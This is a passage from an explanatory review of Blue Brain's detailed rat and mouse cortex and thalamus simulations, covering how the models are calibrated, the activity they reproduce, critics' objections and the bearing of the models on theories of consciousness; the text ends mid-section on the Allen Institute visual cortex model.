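1. Disconnect all the neurons from one another and run one-second simulations with many combinations of mean and noise. This gives the firing rate that each injection produces in each population on its own.
2. Assume, as a first guess, that connecting the neurons will make no difference, and choose injections on that basis.
3. Connect the neurons, run ten simulations of 6.5 seconds, one for each target level, and measure the rates.
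4. For each population, fit an exponential curve that relates its disconnected rate to its connected rate. Use the curve to choose better injections, and go back to step 3.

The first calibration took five rounds. Later ones, for other noise ratios and calcium levels, took three because they started from the first solution. Such a simple method could in principle fail, since each population's rate depends on all the others in complicated ways. Fixing the ratios between the populations' target rates avoids most of this difficulty, because one target then determines the rest.

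The modellers fitted the model to the recorded average firing rates, so matching those averages is no evidence that the model is right. The number of missing synapses is a better check because it played no part in the fitting. For each population, the team estimated the total number of synapses from the length of the dendrites, using the same assumed synapse density as for the 2015 column, and subtracted the synapses already in the model. Populations missing more synapses needed more injected conductance, and the correlation was strong. If the assumed density is wrong, the slope of this relationship changes but the correlation remains. The injection therefore seems to supply about the right relative amount of excitation to each population.

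### The right amount without the pattern

The timing and location of the missing input matter as well as its amount. Neurons in another brain region often fire together, and each may contact many cortical cells, so those cells receive related signals at the same moment. The injected noise is unrelated from cell to cell. Real synapses lie along the dendrites, where nearby inputs can combine before reaching the cell body. The injection skips this stage, which is a serious omission for theories of consciousness that give a special role to the upper dendrites of pyramidal cells.

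Isbister and colleagues discuss both shortcomings. They suggest that the calibration could also work with a more realistic substitute, in which correlated inputs are spread over the dendrites. They predict that this substitute would make the model's spontaneous activity more correlated.

The noise also carries no content. In a living rat, the corresponding synapses carry signals about what the animal is doing, what it has just felt and what state its body is in. The injected conductance doesn't depend on any of these things or on what the modelled cortex has just done, so the modellers could replace it with a different random sequence with the same mean and spread without losing any information.

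The full model partly tests whether such noise can adequately replace connections. Its mid-range connections give a neuron about 45% more internal synapses. The team kept the injection settings from the seven-column patch when it added these connections. Neurons in some parts of the model became highly correlated with one another, while other parts changed only slightly. More independent noise should have had much the same effect everywhere. The team traced the difference mostly to how strongly each part was connected to a core of well-connected areas. The effect of an input evidently depends on which neurons it comes from, and a substitute that matches only the amount of input cannot reproduce that.

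### Playing recorded touch into thalamic fibres

Sensory signals enter the somatosensory model through the endings of two kinds of thalamic fibre, but the model does not include the thalamic cells from which these fibres would grow. One kind comes from the ventral posteromedial nucleus (VPM), which relays touch from the whiskers and face, and the other from the posterior medial nucleus (POm). The simulation represents each fibre as a list of spike times. Each spike reaches every synapse of the fibre after a delay that depends on the synapse's distance along the axon.

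To simulate the flick of a whisker, the team started from recordings of VPM neurons in anaesthetised rats, which show how likely a neuron is to spike at each moment after the whisker moves. They selected 5%, 10% or 15% of the VPM fibres that enter one column, drew a spike time for each from the recorded distribution, and repeated the stimulus ten times at one-second intervals. The whisker movement lasted 3 milliseconds in the thalamic recordings but 2 milliseconds in the cortical recordings chosen for comparison, so the team compressed the tail of the thalamic response. A second version used recordings from awake mice touching an object with their whiskers.

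For a longer stimulus, a whisker held to one side for half a second, the modellers gave the fibres different roles, in proportions taken from earlier work on the thalamus: 58% signalled the whisker's velocity, 20% the direction of movement, 11% its position and 11% its acceleration. A formula turned the movement into a firing rate for each fibre, up to 150 spikes per second, and a random process generated spikes from those rates.

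Nothing in the model ties these fibres to whiskers. The model leaves out the whisker area, so the whisker signals enter cortex that serves other parts of the body. In the full model, the team sent them to the forelimb area. To imitate an experiment on vision, the team sent a pattern of moving stripes through the 937 VPM fibres of a single column. The cortical neurons receive spikes in either case, and whether those spikes stand for a bent whisker or a striped screen depends only on how the modellers describe them. In an animal, it depends on whether the fibre is connected to the skin or the eye. On a theory that an experience gets its content from the brain's connections with the world, the simulated spikes have at most the content that the modellers assign to them.

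The simulated cortex cannot affect its own input, because the modellers have to fix the time course of every input before the simulation starts. If they silenced every cortical neuron halfway through a run, the thalamic fibres would carry on with exactly the same spikes. A living cortex has some control over its input. Cells in layer 6 send axons back to the thalamus, where they influence which signals get through, and the animal can move its whiskers to change what it feels next. The model's layer 6 cells spike, but there is no thalamus to receive the spikes. Replaying the recordings from awake mice does not restore this control either, because those mice moved their own whiskers to touch the object, and the model gets the sensory result without the movement.

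### Calcium and the reliability of synapses

The rest of the brain also changes the cortex's overall state, for instance between sleep and waking. In the models, the simplest setting that affects this state is the calcium concentration outside the cells.

A spike triggers transmitter release by letting this calcium into the end of the axon, and release rises steeply with the calcium concentration. If the release probability rose with the fourth power of the concentration, for example, an increase from 1.05 to 1.10 millimolar (mM) would raise the probability by about a fifth. Isbister and colleagues worked within that range because measurements in living brains suggest 1.0–1.1 mM.

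At higher extracellular calcium concentrations, the neurons influence one another more reliably and their activity becomes more synchronous, while at lower ones each neuron's own noise mostly determines when it fires. In the 2015 column, Markram and colleagues found a sharp transition between synchronous and asynchronous activity. The modellers keep the concentration fixed during a run, so nothing the simulated cortex does can move it between the two regimes.

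### Two models of acetylcholine

In a living brain, neuromodulators exert much of the control over such changes of state. One of them, acetylcholine, reaches the cortex mainly from the basal forebrain, a region beneath it. Acetylcholine levels are high during waking and REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and low during the deeper stages of sleep.

Ramaswamy and colleagues simulated the effects of acetylcholine on a virtual slice made from copies of the 2015 column, without modelling the cells or fibres that release it. They collected published experiments that applied acetylcholine or a similar drug to slices of cortex, and drew two curves from the results. One shows how much each dose depolarises a neuron, which the model reproduces by injecting a steady current into the cell body. The other shows how much each dose weakens the neuron's synapses, which the model reproduces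 by lowering the release probability $U$. At the highest dose, 200 micromolar, the average failure rate of a connection rose from 14% to 55%.

Without acetylcholine, the slice produced synchronous bursts about 1.7 times per second, much like the slow rhythm of deep sleep. At 200 micromolar it fired irregularly, as the waking cortex does. The activity switched from one pattern to the other at about 75 micromolar. This result agrees with a long-standing view of what acetylcholine does, and the team had not adjusted the model to produce it.

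The team also tested each effect separately. Lowering only the release probability made the network asynchronous sooner and more abruptly, while depolarising the neurons without lowering the release probability made the synchronous bursts more frequent. In this model, then, synchrony is lost because the synapses weaken, as they also do when calcium falls. The team describes calcium and acetylcholine as a "push-pull" switch, with high calcium favouring synchrony and high acetylcholine opposing it. One reason for caution is that the model gives every type of cell and synapse the same response to acetylcholine. The team calls this a gross generalisation, since in experiments acetylcholine inhibits some cells in layer 4.

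The newest work in this line adds the fibres themselves. In *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* (2026), Colangelo, Muñoz and colleagues stained the brains of two-week-old rats and measured the density of the swellings from which fibres release acetylcholine, serotonin and probably dopamine. They then placed release sites at matching densities in a seven-column patch of the somatosensory model, which had about 164,000 neurons in their version. The modelled fibres are straight vertical lines, and their number is a rough estimate. For acetylcholine, the team divided the 7,312 cells counted in one nucleus of the basal forebrain by 26, because the patch is one twenty-sixth of the modelled area, and got 281 fibres.

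In this version, acetylcholine excites pyramidal cells in layers 5 and 6 and inhibits those in layers 2 to 4. The team put the network into a slow, synchronous rhythm of about two cycles per second, then activated the fibres at about 20 spikes per second for two seconds. When acetylcholine acted only at synapses, the power of the slow rhythm fell by 68%. When it spread through a small sphere around each release site, the power fell by 78% with a tenth of the fibres active and by 99% with nine-tenths active. The team considers the larger reductions unrealistic and takes this as evidence for release at synapses or only weak spreading. Dopamine and serotonin also weakened the slow rhythm, and serotonin produced a faster one of 5–8 cycles per second. These two results are less certain because much of the data on how cells respond came from other areas of cortex.

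In both studies, acetylcholine breaks up synchrony. In the 2018 model, this depends on weaker release at cortical synapses, an effect left out of the 2026 model because the authors lacked the measurements to set it for each type of synapse. Getting the same result from different assumptions could mean that it is robust, or that these networks lose synchrony so easily that the result is weak evidence of how acetylcholine really works. Colangelo and colleagues also ran their network at an effective calcium level of 1.7 mM, well above the range that Isbister's team took from living brains, and they note that its rhythms differ from those of behaving animals.

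Neither model contains the cells that control when a neuromodulator is released. The experimenters set the dose in one model and supply the spike trains in the other.

### Simulating the thalamus itself

*Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* (Iavarone, Simko and colleagues, 2023) describes the Blue Brain Project's separate model of mouse thalamus, built with much the same methods as the cortical models. The model has about six million synapses. Roughly 9,000 of its neurons are relay cells, which would send touch signals from the body to the cortex. Another 4,900 belong to the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin sheet of inhibitory cells beside the relay nuclei. The relay cells excite the reticular cells, which inhibit the relay cells. Gap junctions also link the reticular cells to one another.

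To simulate a wake-like state, the modellers sent irregular background spikes through two sets of fibres, one carrying signals from the body and the other from the cortex. The thalamic neurons then fired single spikes at low rates, as they do in an animal that is awake but resting.

The thalamus's output depends on what the cortex sends it, and a cortex-only simulation that plays back a fixed thalamic recording cannot include that dependence. In one experiment, a team stimulated the sensory fibres eight times per second. The thalamic relay cells responded well to the first stimulus but poorly to the rest, because the synapses had run short of transmitter. When the team activated the cortical fibres 200 milliseconds beforehand, the relay cells responded more often to the later stimuli. This effect was greatest for stimuli that arrived about ten times per second.

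For a sleep-like state, the modellers switched the cortical background off for half a second and on again for half a second. This imitates the alternation of silent "down" states and active "up" states in the sleeping cortex. During the up states, the model produced spindle-like oscillations. Spindles are short trains of waves that grow and then fade, and they are typical of light sleep. In the model, they develop as follows:

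1. Cortical input makes the reticular cells fire bursts, which strongly inhibit the relay cells.
2. The inhibition lowers the relay cells' voltage and primes a type of calcium channel that is inactive at higher voltages.
3. When the inhibition fades, these channels open and the relay cells rebound with a burst of their own.
4. That burst excites the reticular cells again, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle recruits more neurons, so the oscillation grows. It fades as the synapses weaken and the reticular cells increasingly inhibit one another. When the team made one set of synapses recover faster, with a time constant 85% of the normal value, the oscillation never stopped. It did not develop without gap junctions.

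Many researchers had thought that the growing and fading of spindles required an exchange between thalamus and cortex. The model shows that the thalamus and its reticular nucleus can produce it by themselves, at least under these conditions. The modellers fitted only the cells and synapses and did not tune the network to make spindles, so this result is stronger than the cortical model's match in average firing rates. A later study, *Biophysical modeling of thalamic reticular nucleus subpopulations*, reused the circuit to examine how different types of reticular cell contribute to spindles, again with simulated cortical up and down states.

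The modellers switch the thalamic model from waking to a sleep-like state by interrupting the cortical signal, much as the cortical models change state when someone alters the calcium or acetylcholine. Iavarone and colleagues also imitated the change to deeper sleep by injecting currents that raised the voltage of the reticular cells and lowered that of the relay cells. The spindles weakened and then ceased, while the up and down states continued because the modellers were supplying them.

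The authors list the lack of two-way connections with the cortex as a limitation and propose joining the model to a cortical one. The cortical model would then need axons from layer 6 to the thalamus, and the relay cells would have to generate the spikes that now come from a list. The modellers would also have to recalibrate the background noise, because the thalamus would supply part of the input that the noise now replaces. The noise would still have to stand in for the brainstem and every other region outside the two models.

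## Which cortical activity the Blue Brain models reproduce

Both cortical models become active when they receive extrinsic input, and their builders can then compare the activity with recordings from real brains. They call the activity "in vivo-like" when it matches chosen measurements from living animals, such as how often neurons fire and how soon they respond to a touch. A network can match some of these measurements and fail others, so the label depends on which ones are chosen. The 2015 column produced the results that made the project famous, but the somatosensory model has since replaced it as the team's best account of living cortex.

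### Bursts and irregular firing in the 2015 column

Markram and colleagues first built a virtual brain slice of about 140,000 neurons, gave every cell a steady depolarising current and set the calcium concentration to 2 mM, the usual level in slice experiments. The neurons fired together in bursts about once a second. In a single column, each burst began in layer 5, moved down to layer 6 and then spread up to layers 4, 3 and 2. When the team lowered the calcium to 1 mM, the bursts stopped and the neurons fired irregularly and largely independently.

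The team then laid real slices of cortex on an array of 60 electrodes and changed the calcium in the same way. The slices also fired in bursts at high calcium and irregularly at low calcium. This is among the strongest results from the 2015 column, because the modellers had not tuned the network to produce the switch between these patterns and found it in the simulation before they looked for it in tissue.

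The model's response to thalamic input probably depends on calcium because calcium affects excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones. Lowering calcium from 2 to 1.3 mM reduced the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory responses by a factor of about 3.5. Above a certain calcium level, inhibition can't contain the excitation. At 2 mM, spikes in only four thalamic fibres set off an all-or-none wave that crossed a block of seven columns. At 1.25 mM, the response grew with the number of active fibres and stayed close to where they entered. Versions of the column built from measurements of five individual rats all had a sharp transition, at calcium levels between 1.23 and 1.31 mM.

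The low-calcium simulation fires irregularly, as waking cortex does, but this alone is weak evidence of consciousness. The cortical slices recorded on electrodes also switched to irregular firing when calcium fell, and hardly anyone would say that they woke up. Irregular firing may still be necessary for consciousness.

The bursts also only partly resemble activity in sleeping cortex. Markram and colleagues acknowledge that the column doesn't reproduce the up and down states of sleep, and suggest that these may require the thalamus, other cortical areas, neurons that fire rhythmically on their own, or neuromodulators.

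The team also varied the size of the network. Small networks needed a lot of calcium to burst. The required level fell as the network grew and stopped falling at about the size of the column. From this and similar results, the team concluded that the column is the smallest unit that can do the cortex's information processing. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the team had measured how easily networks of different sizes burst and how similarly their parts fired, neither of which measures information processing.

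### Comparisons with living animals, without retuning

Markram and colleagues next tried to reproduce published experiments on living animals in the model without changing any of its parameters, which they called a "zero tweak" strategy. To imitate the flick of a whisker, they sent one pulse through 60 thalamic fibres. Most responses came within 10–20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells generally responded first, as in anaesthetised rats. Fewer cells responded by firing less in the model than in the rats.

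In the model, excitatory and inhibitory inputs to neurons rose and fell together and mostly cancelled out. Theorists had proposed that this balance makes cortical neurons fire so irregularly. Groups of three layer 5 neurons fired in precisely timed sequences like those experimenters had found in living rats. As in living animals, some neurons ("choristers") followed the activity of the whole population and others ("soloists") fired independently of it, though the model had rather more choristers.

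These results depended on the calcium level, however. The modellers ran all these simulations near the transition, at about 1.25 mM. When they lowered the level to 1.0 mM, the timed sequences disappeared, and far into the asynchronous regime there were no longer any clear soloists or choristers. But the team cites measurements of 0.9–1.1 mM in living brains, so the column resembled living cortex best at a calcium level above the normal range. The somatosensory model removes this discrepancy because it gives its best results at 1.05 mM.

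### Noise, chaos and reliable spikes

A neuron in a living cortex rarely responds the same way twice to the same stimulus. Some of this variation might be noise, and some might be signals from parts of the brain the experimenter isn't recording. In a simulation, the modellers control every input, so they can tell the two apart.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran the 2015 column and saved its complete state. They then continued the run twice from that state, using different random numbers for the synapses and the other sources of noise, and repeated the procedure with 40 saved states. Within 20 milliseconds, a neuron's voltages in the two continuations differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. The correlation between the voltages decayed even faster, with a time constant of about 12 milliseconds, though a faint similarity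 lasted for up to 400 milliseconds. Without a stimulus, then, the neurons' voltages in this model depend very little on the network's state half a second earlier.

To find out whether noise alone was responsible, the team fixed the random numbers so that the column would repeat itself exactly unless disturbed. They then added one spike to one of the 31,000 neurons. The runs with and without the extra spike still ended up about as different as before, although they took longer to diverge. Even a current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had this effect. The network is therefore chaotic in the mathematical sense, because it amplifies small differences until the whole pattern of activity changes. In the full model, most of those small differences come from the random release of transmitter at synapses, and very few come from the random opening of ion channels.

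A stimulus can partly overcome the chaos. The team played the same recorded spikes into the thalamic fibres 30 times. The neurons' voltages became more similar across runs, and a small group of neurons spiked at almost exactly the same times in every run. When two runs continued from the same saved state, they still diverged as fast as before, but they now returned to a shared response to the stimulus.

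The thalamus can do this even though, in the model, its fibres make only 7% of the connections onto layer 4 neurons and less than 3% of those onto layer 6 neurons. Nolte and colleagues tested whether the thalamic input was enough by itself. They gave each neuron the thalamic spikes from a stimulated run, but replaced the spikes from its cortical neighbours with ones recorded without a stimulus. Only neurons close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable, so in the intact network the connections between cortical neurons must amplify the thalamic signal and pass on its precise timing.

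These experiments illustrate what a detailed simulation can contribute, since nobody can save the state of a living brain and run it twice. Their main weakness is again the calcium level. The team ran most of them at 1.25 mM calcium, and reliability was much lower when they reduced it.

### Cliques, cavities and "eleven dimensions"

In *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link*, Reimann, Nolte and colleagues (2017) studied the column's wiring with algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that describes how shapes are joined and where they have holes. Their basic unit was the directed clique, a kind of ordered group that the team later counted in the somatosensory model. In a clique of four neurons, A connects to B, C and D; B connects to C and D; and C connects to D.

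Mathematicians draw two connected points as a line, three as a triangle and four as a solid tetrahedron, which have one, two and three dimensions. By the same rule, a clique of $n$ neurons has dimension $n-1$, although the shapes for cliques of more than four neurons cannot be drawn in ordinary space.

The column contained cliques of up to seven or eight neurons (dimension 6 or 7) and as many as 80 million cliques of four. Random networks with the same number of connections had far fewer. The team also looked for cliques in slices of rat cortex, recording from up to 12 neurons at a time. In 55 experiments they found many cliques of up to four neurons and one of five. They found fewer cliques when they sampled the model in the same way, so the real cortex may be even more organised than the model.

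Cliques can also surround a gap, which the team calls a cavity. For example, eight triangles can form a hollow octahedron with a neuron at each of its six corners. If one more connection joins two opposite corners, tetrahedra fill the octahedron and the cavity disappears. The column had cavities of dimension 5, while none of the comparison networks had any above dimension 4.

In 2017, the press reported that the brain works in up to eleven dimensions. This number can only refer to the size of a clique, a group of neurons that are all connected to one another. A clique of twelve neurons has dimension 11. That is higher than the 6 or 7 that Reimann and colleagues found in the column, but by the same rule, the somatosensory model's groups of 19 neurons have dimension 18. The neurons sit in three-dimensional space, and the mathematics doesn't imply that thoughts take place in a hidden one. Markram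 encouraged this more exotic reading. In *How Blue is the Sky?*, the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac (2021) quotes him comparing researchers to "flatlanders trying to understand 3D shapes".

The team also found that pairs of neurons that belonged to many large cliques fired in a more correlated way. They then considered only active connections, where a spike in one neuron was soon followed by a spike in the next. About 50 milliseconds after a stimulus began, these connections started to form cavities. Cavities of higher dimension appeared as the simpler ones declined, and then the whole structure collapsed. The same sequence occurred with all nine stimuli. The team conjectured that cliques represent features of a stimulus and cavities represent associations between features. If they are right, the result might bear on how the brain combines separate features into one perception. But the sequence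 is equally compatible with a wave of activity passing through layers with different wiring, and the team did find that the cavities of higher dimension formed as the activity moved deeper into layers 5 and 6.

To test how much the cliques matter, a Blue Brain team later rewired the column's excitatory connections in *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*. They kept the number of connections between each pair of cell types but ignored the shapes of individual cells, which greatly reduced the number of cliques. The team called the resulting changes in activity "nuanced". Some firing patterns shifted, and the correlation between two neurons depended less on their positions in cliques. Large cliques therefore influence the details of the activity, but the column can still be active in roughly the usual way with fewer of them.

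### Firing rates and whisker responses in the somatosensory model

The somatosensory model reproduces recorded average firing rates because the modellers calibrated its extrinsic input to match them. They did not fit how rates vary between neurons, but in the model, as in living cortex, most neurons fire rarely and a few fire often, with an average of about one spike per second in most groups. During 50 seconds of simulated activity, between 6.6% and 42.5% of the neurons in each group spiked at least once.

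Isbister and colleagues then tested the seven-column patch with simulated whisker flicks. They tried 72 combinations of calcium level, noise, overall firing rate and number of active thalamic fibres, and compared the delay and decay of the responses with recordings from anaesthetised rats. Twenty-one combinations passed, and they lay next to one another in the range of possible settings, which makes it less likely that they passed by chance. In most layers inhibitory neurons responded before excitatory ones, and neurons further from the thalamus responded later, as they do in the rat. The size of the responses relative to the background activity, which was not a criterion for passing, also agreed well with the recordings over much of this range.

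The successful settings had firing rates of 10–50% of the recorded ones, which fits the team's view that the recorded averages are too high. Independent recordings from single cells in the same part of the rat's cortex support this view, giving rates of 0.05–0.15 spikes per second, compared with 0.8–1.5 from electrodes outside the cells. On this view, the true rates are about 30% of the recorded ones, the level the team used for most of its later experiments.

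The model gets some things wrong even at the best settings:

- Layer 1 shows no clear response to the stimulus.
- Inhibitory neurons in layer 4, which respond very quickly in the rat, respond too late.
- In awake mice, inhibitory cells that contain the protein parvalbumin (PV+ cells, which include most basket cells) respond before those that contain somatostatin (Sst+ cells). In the model, the two groups sometimes respond together.
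- The team predicts that 2–9% of neurons respond to a whisker flick. It describes this as close to measurements from living animals, but those are 10–20%.

Isbister and colleagues trace the timing errors among inhibitory cells to how they connected the model's thalamic fibres, which contact every dendrite in the right layer equally. Real fibres may favour PV+ cells, but the existing data don't show whether they do this by making more synapses or stronger ones, so the team left the wiring unchanged.

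### Five recreated experiments

Isbister and colleagues present their model's ability to recreate five laboratory experiments as the main evidence for it. Two of these are the whisker flick in anaesthetised rats and a study of awake mice touching an object with their whiskers. The team used these two to calibrate the model but kept its settings fixed for the other three, which are therefore stronger evidence.

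One of those three concerned the route by which touch signals reach layers 2 and 3. Experimenters had used optogenetics, a technique for switching chosen neurons on or off with light, to silence pyramidal cells in layer 4 while moving a rat's or mouse's whisker. This weakened the voltage response of pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. Isbister's team silenced the same cells in the model and got the same result. They then left the layer 4 cells active and cut only their connections to the pyramidal cells above, which is impossible in an animal. The response fell by almost as much, which suggests that layer 4 excites those cells directly rather than through inhibitory neurons. Cutting the connections from layer 5 had a much smaller effect, and cutting those from layer 6 had almost none.

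The team also simulated an experiment in which researchers had shown mice striped patterns of varying contrast while using light to excite certain inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex. In a single column of the model, the responses of 228 pyramidal cells and 259 inhibitory PV+ cells depended reliably on contrast. When the team excited the PV+ cells, those cells responded more to contrast and the pyramidal cells responded less, as in the mice. The equations the original researchers had used to describe the effect also fitted the model.

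The researchers found Sst+ cells with reliable contrast responses in the mice, but none of the model's Sst+ cells responded reliably to contrast. Sst+ cells are the only large inhibitory group whose output synapses the model puts in the right places, so getting a cell's anatomy right does not guarantee that it will behave correctly.

The last of the five experiments tested how well different inhibitory cells detect a signal sent by pyramidal cells as a change in their firing rate or in how closely they fire together. Stimulating ten pyramidal cells was enough in the original slice experiment but had hardly any effect in the model, where the team got clear results by stimulating 1,000. They had expected a difference because they ran the model under conditions like those in a living brain, with less reliable synapses and more background activity. That makes sense, but it also makes the comparison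 a weak test of the model, since a close match would have been surprising and the mismatch is easily explained.

So only the experiments on layer 4 and on visual contrast are fairly independent tests under comparable conditions. The model passed the first and did well on most of the second. This is respectable for a network that nobody tuned to either experiment, but a narrower achievement than five successful recreations would suggest.

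### Spread between subregions, and runaway bursts

The full model of 4.2 million neurons can send activity from one subregion to another, which a single column or a small patch can't do. When the team delivered the whisker stimulus to the forelimb area, they saw a response within about 350 micrometres of the stimulated spot, much like the response in the small patch. Weaker responses appeared 60–100 milliseconds later at several distant places, in areas that receive many mid-range connections from the stimulated one, while other areas stayed at their usual level. The signal therefore follows particular routes and doesn't simply spread outwards.

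The response in the main downstream area was confined to layer 6. Isbister and colleagues point out that they stimulated a feedback-type pathway, whose synapses lie mostly in layers 1 and 6. This may be the whole explanation, but layer 6 also seems too prominent in the model's spontaneous activity, which includes short packets of synchronised firing that occur only in that layer, whereas similar events in living rodents also involve layer 5.

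The uneven mid-range connections also made spontaneous activity vary from place to place. Neurons within about 400 micrometres of each other tended to fire together, and the upper-limb area was more active and more synchronised than its surroundings.

The full model was stable when the team aimed for 10–25% of the recorded firing rates. At a target of 30%, the whole network began to burst in highly synchronous, all-or-nothing events, which the team compares to epilepsy. The small patch had worked well at 30% and burst only at the most extreme combination of settings. Isbister and colleagues interpret the full model's bursting as a prediction that this part of the cortex cannot sustain higher rates. However, the extrinsic input was still at the level calibrated for the small patch, and firing rates in the most active areas reached 30–35% of the recorded ones even when the target was 25%. The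 bursts may therefore be due only to too much excitation, in which case a new calibration might remove them.

Generalised epileptic seizures usually make people lose consciousness, so a theory could reasonably treat a bursting simulation differently from a stable one. A small adjustment can move this model from one state to the other.

### Cell assemblies and learning

Two follow-up studies looked for activity closer to a function. In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) searched the responses of 186,665 model neurons for cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. Many neuroscientists suspect that such groups represent objects or memories. The team found assemblies that became active one after another, in an order that depended on the stimulus. They then tested how well a neuron's connections predict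 which assembly it belongs to. Knowing its thalamic inputs reduced the uncertainty about its assembly by up to 30%, knowing its connections with other cortical neurons by up to 22%, and knowing the arrangement of synapses on its dendrites by up to 10%. A simpler model built from point neurons, which have no dendrites, would miss this last and smallest contribution.

In *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025) added a learning rule to the model in which a moderate, prolonged rise of calcium inside a synapse weakens it and a larger rise strengthens it. They simulated ten minutes of activity in 211,712 neurons while repeatedly presenting ten patterns of thalamic input in random order.

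This model settled down, whereas many earlier models with learning synapses became unstable because active neurons strengthened their connections and so became even more active. Most of the changes happened in the first minute or two, and fewer than 18% of the connections changed. Connections weakened more often than they strengthened, but the increases were larger. When the network started out bursting, the learning rule made its activity asynchronous within a minute. At the end of the ten minutes, the network's responses were more reliable and differed more clearly between patterns. The team also checked some predictions about which synapses should change, using MICrONS, the electron microscope reconstruction of mouse visual cortex, and reported that they held.

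The network learned in the sense that past input changed its later responses, but this learning did not serve any behaviour. The ten patterns came in random order regardless of what the network did, so no response could lead to a better result than another, and the model had no body with which to use what it had learned.

A similar reservation applies to the results that look most like perception. Markram and colleagues showed that many layer 5 neurons in the 2015 column respond differently to two inputs that enter the cortex 150 micrometres apart, so a researcher can tell from their spikes which input it was. But no published experiment on either model shows that the simulated cortex itself uses such differences to recognise anything, choose between actions or guide a movement. Isbister and colleagues list perception and task performance among the questions for future work. Theories that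 define consciousness by what a system can do with information need this evidence, though theories that require only a certain kind of physical organisation may not.

### The dispute over what the models explain

Critics have long argued that all this detail adds little understanding. In Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, published when the 2015 column appeared, the theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith said, "The complexity of the model far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured." Eliasmith had a rival approach to defend, since his group had built Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. If a model with a few equations also switches between bursts and irregular firing, then the shapes of 31,000 neurons are not part of the explanation. Markram replied that the column was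 an imperfect first draft that would improve as new data came in.

Sparse firing and spontaneous travelling waves appear in the Blue Brain simulations and in living brains, but Frégnac points out that they also appear in large models with far less biological detail. He draws on a review by the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who proposed an "imitation game" based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In this game, a trained observer tries to tell recordings of a brain from recordings of a simulation. Koch and Buice propose that modellers should add a mechanism only if it makes a difference the observer can detect. Frégnac argues that, by this standard, much of the column's detail is probably irrelevant to some of its main predictions. The settings that control the network's excitability come largely from simple formulas for transmitter release, which would work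 just as well in a simpler model.

*Charismatic and Visionary Leaders*, an essay that looks back on Markram's plans, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It accepts that biological detail matters but objects that Markram's method averages it away, and so avoids the hard question of how a brain's activity depends on the particular properties of its neurons and connections. The 2015 column results give this complaint some support, because versions based on different rats changed from one kind of activity to the other at different calcium levels. But the team built those separate versions and measured the difference, which weakens the complaint a little.

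The builders' main defence is their rule against adjusting cells and synapses to improve the network's behaviour. Modellers with millions of adjustable numbers could fit almost any recording, so a good fit would not show that their model was right. Isbister and colleagues had only ten free parameters. They argue that when the network behaves like living cortex in an experiment not used in the fitting, it probably does so for the right reasons.

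This is a good answer to the charge of overfitting, and the layer 4 experiment is the best example of it. It doesn't answer Eliasmith's complaint that the activity is too simple to need such a complicated explanation. To answer him, the builders have to remove a detail and show that something important changes. They have done this several times, with mixed results. Removing the random release of transmitter made the network's activity diverge much more slowly. Removing many of the large cliques changed little. When the team corrected the wiring of the inhibitory cells to match the mouse data, responses became stronger in layers 2 and 3, weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer. Some of the detail therefore matters, though apparently not all of it, and the team could not have learned which parts matter from a simpler model.

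Frégnac also argues that lifelike patterns do not show that a simulation has reproduced meaningful functional states, and that equating its ongoing activity with that of a conscious brain would go "one bridge too far". He is right that the resemblance proves little, since brain slices in a dish and much simpler models share so much of it. But his objection is to judging consciousness by the general appearance of the activity. A theory that ties consciousness to a particular mechanism has to be tested by checking whether the model contains that mechanism and whether it works.

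## Detailed models of visual, motor and whole mouse cortex

Other groups have built detailed models of cortex by different methods. Comparing them with Blue Brain's helps show which results come from the cortex's organisation and which come from one team's methods. The main ones all model mouse cortex: the Allen Institute's model of visual cortex, a model of motor cortex from a team led at the State University of New York, and a model of the whole cortex that ran on a Japanese supercomputer. All three contain only cortical neurons. They differ in how much of a neuron's biology they include, and the largest isn't the most detailed.

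### Visual cortex with the detail in the middle

The Allen Institute in Seattle published its model of primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes) in 2020, with Yazan Billeh as first author. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the team put more emphasis than Blue Brain did on data from the specific circuit they were modelling, so they needed less data from other species and brain regions.

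Neurons at the edge of any simulated block of cortex have no neighbours on one side and behave abnormally. Billeh's team dealt with this by surrounding the core of their model with neurons that take less computation to simulate. *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations* reports 51,978 detailed neurons in a core 400 micrometres in radius and 178,946 point neurons in a ring around it.

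This model is less detailed than Blue Brain's. Each core neuron has a full branching shape, but its voltage-dependent ion channels are all at the cell body. The dendrites are passive, so voltage fades as it spreads along them, and no branch can produce its own spike. The model therefore lacks the mechanism proposed by any theory that gives active dendrites a special role, however well the firing rates match.

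The visual input is more realistic than Blue Brain's. A module that imitates the visual part of the thalamus can turn any movie into spikes. Each unit covers a small patch of the screen. It takes a weighted sum of the brightness there over the recent past, converts the sum into a firing rate and produces spikes at that rate. The spikes are therefore calculated from what is on the screen, using a method based on the real visual pathway, whereas in Blue Brain's vision experiment only the modellers' description linked the spikes to a visual stimulus. As in Blue Brain's models, though, the cortex cannot influence its own input.

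The Allen team also built a version with the same wiring but only point neurons. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, the paper on the institute's simulation software, compares both versions with recordings from mice watching stripes drift in eight directions. Billeh and colleagues concluded that the two versions performed similarly in their firing rates. This supports Eliasmith's complaint about unnecessary complexity, at least on that measure.

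Neuron shape matters more for the local field potential, the slower voltage that an electrode picks up from currents in the surrounding tissue. The follow-up study on current sinks and sources compared both this voltage and the spikes in the detailed model with recordings from 58 mice that saw a bright flash. Changing the strengths of the model's synapses mainly altered the firing rates, while moving the synapses to other parts of the dendrites mainly altered the pattern of currents. A point neuron can't reproduce the second result because it has no dendrites.

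### Training the connection weights

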